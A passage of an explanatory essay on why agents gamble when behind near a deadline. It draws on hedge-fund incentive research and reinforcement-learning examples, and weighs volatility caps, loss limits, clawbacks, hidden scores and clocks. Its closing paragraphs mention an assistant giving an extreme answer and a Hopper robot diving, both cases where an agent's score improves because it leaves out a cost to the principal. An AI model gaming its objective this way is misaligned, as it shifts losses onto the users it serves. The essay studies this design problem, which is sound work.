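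Other work finds both caution and gambling after losses. In *The Economics of Hedge Funds* (2013), the manager reduces borrowing after losses to keep the fund alive. *Delegated Portfolio Management and Risk Taking of Hedge Funds* reports evidence of gambling for resurrection when fund values are low, and notes that this can still occur when managers plan over several years. Models also differ on the effect of the fixed management fee. Drechsler finds that it makes managers more careful because they don't want to lose it, while *Hedge fund fee structure and risk exposure* finds that it encourages risk by insuring the manager against a bad year.

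### Restricting actions and information

A designer can leave the objective alone and limit what the agent does. A cap on volatility prevents the agent from gambling but leaves the incentive in place. In the earlier example of an agent 3 behind with four units of time left, a cap that rules out the gamble lowers the chance of success from 15.9% to 6.7%. A cap can also make people quit. In Drechsler's model, a manager who can take any amount of risk never chooses to leave the fund, but one who faces a binding limit may do best to leave after losses.

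A limit on losses prevents the worst results, but it can also act as a floor on the agent's result. If the agent's run stops at a loss of 10 and the position can lose another 90 before anyone closes it, the agent has the same incentive as the assistant to ignore that 90.

A *clawback* takes back pay if damage comes to light later. It reduces truncation until the clawback period ends. A manager can still profit from a gamble if the loss emerges after that period or exceeds what the manager can repay.

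Hiding rivals' scores stops players from responding to their rank, but it doesn't stop them from gambling. Nutz and Zhang's players never see a rival's score, yet the single prize still leads half of them to lose almost everything. Hiding the agent's own score would stop it from changing tactics when it falls behind or takes the lead, even when the change would be useful. Hiding the clock keeps the agent in Last Moment out of the trap, but it made training less stable in Pardo and colleagues' experiments.

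If the end is unpredictable, the agent cannot plan for a last step. But a high chance of ending soon has much the same effect as a short horizon, as the hedge-fund example shows. A player who is behind also still benefits from volatility, since Cabral and Anderson found the same pattern in a contest with no deadline.

### When the late gamble is correct

All these changes assume that the gamble is a fault. McMillen and Veloso worry instead that an agent built to maximise its score will fail to win games it could have won, as happened in their random games. A hockey coach paid by goal difference would never pull the goalie, and the team would earn fewer points in the standings.

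If the principal (the person or organisation the agent acts for) cares only about winning, any change that stops a worthwhile gamble lowers the success rate. In the last step of robot football, a weight of 1 on goal difference prevents an average loss of 0.25 goals but eliminates four out of every five draws. This tradeoff is bad for a team in a knockout match, where the margin of defeat doesn't matter.

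The weight should therefore reflect what a goal is worth to the principal. If goal difference occasionally decides league places, a goal might be worth a tenth of the difference between a draw and a defeat. Attacking then gains 0.20 from extra draws and loses 0.025 in goal difference, so the team should still attack unless each goal is worth more than 0.8. A designer who chooses a larger weight only because the gamble looks reckless has changed the task's objective.

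This defence applies to a threshold that the principal shares, but not to the assistant's extreme answer, because the user bears the full loss of 100 and would be better off with the moderate answer in every round. It also doesn't apply to Hopper's dive if the designer wants a robot that keeps moving. In both cases, the agent's score improves only because the score leaves out a cost to the principal, so counting that cost doesn't sacrifice any success the principal wanted.
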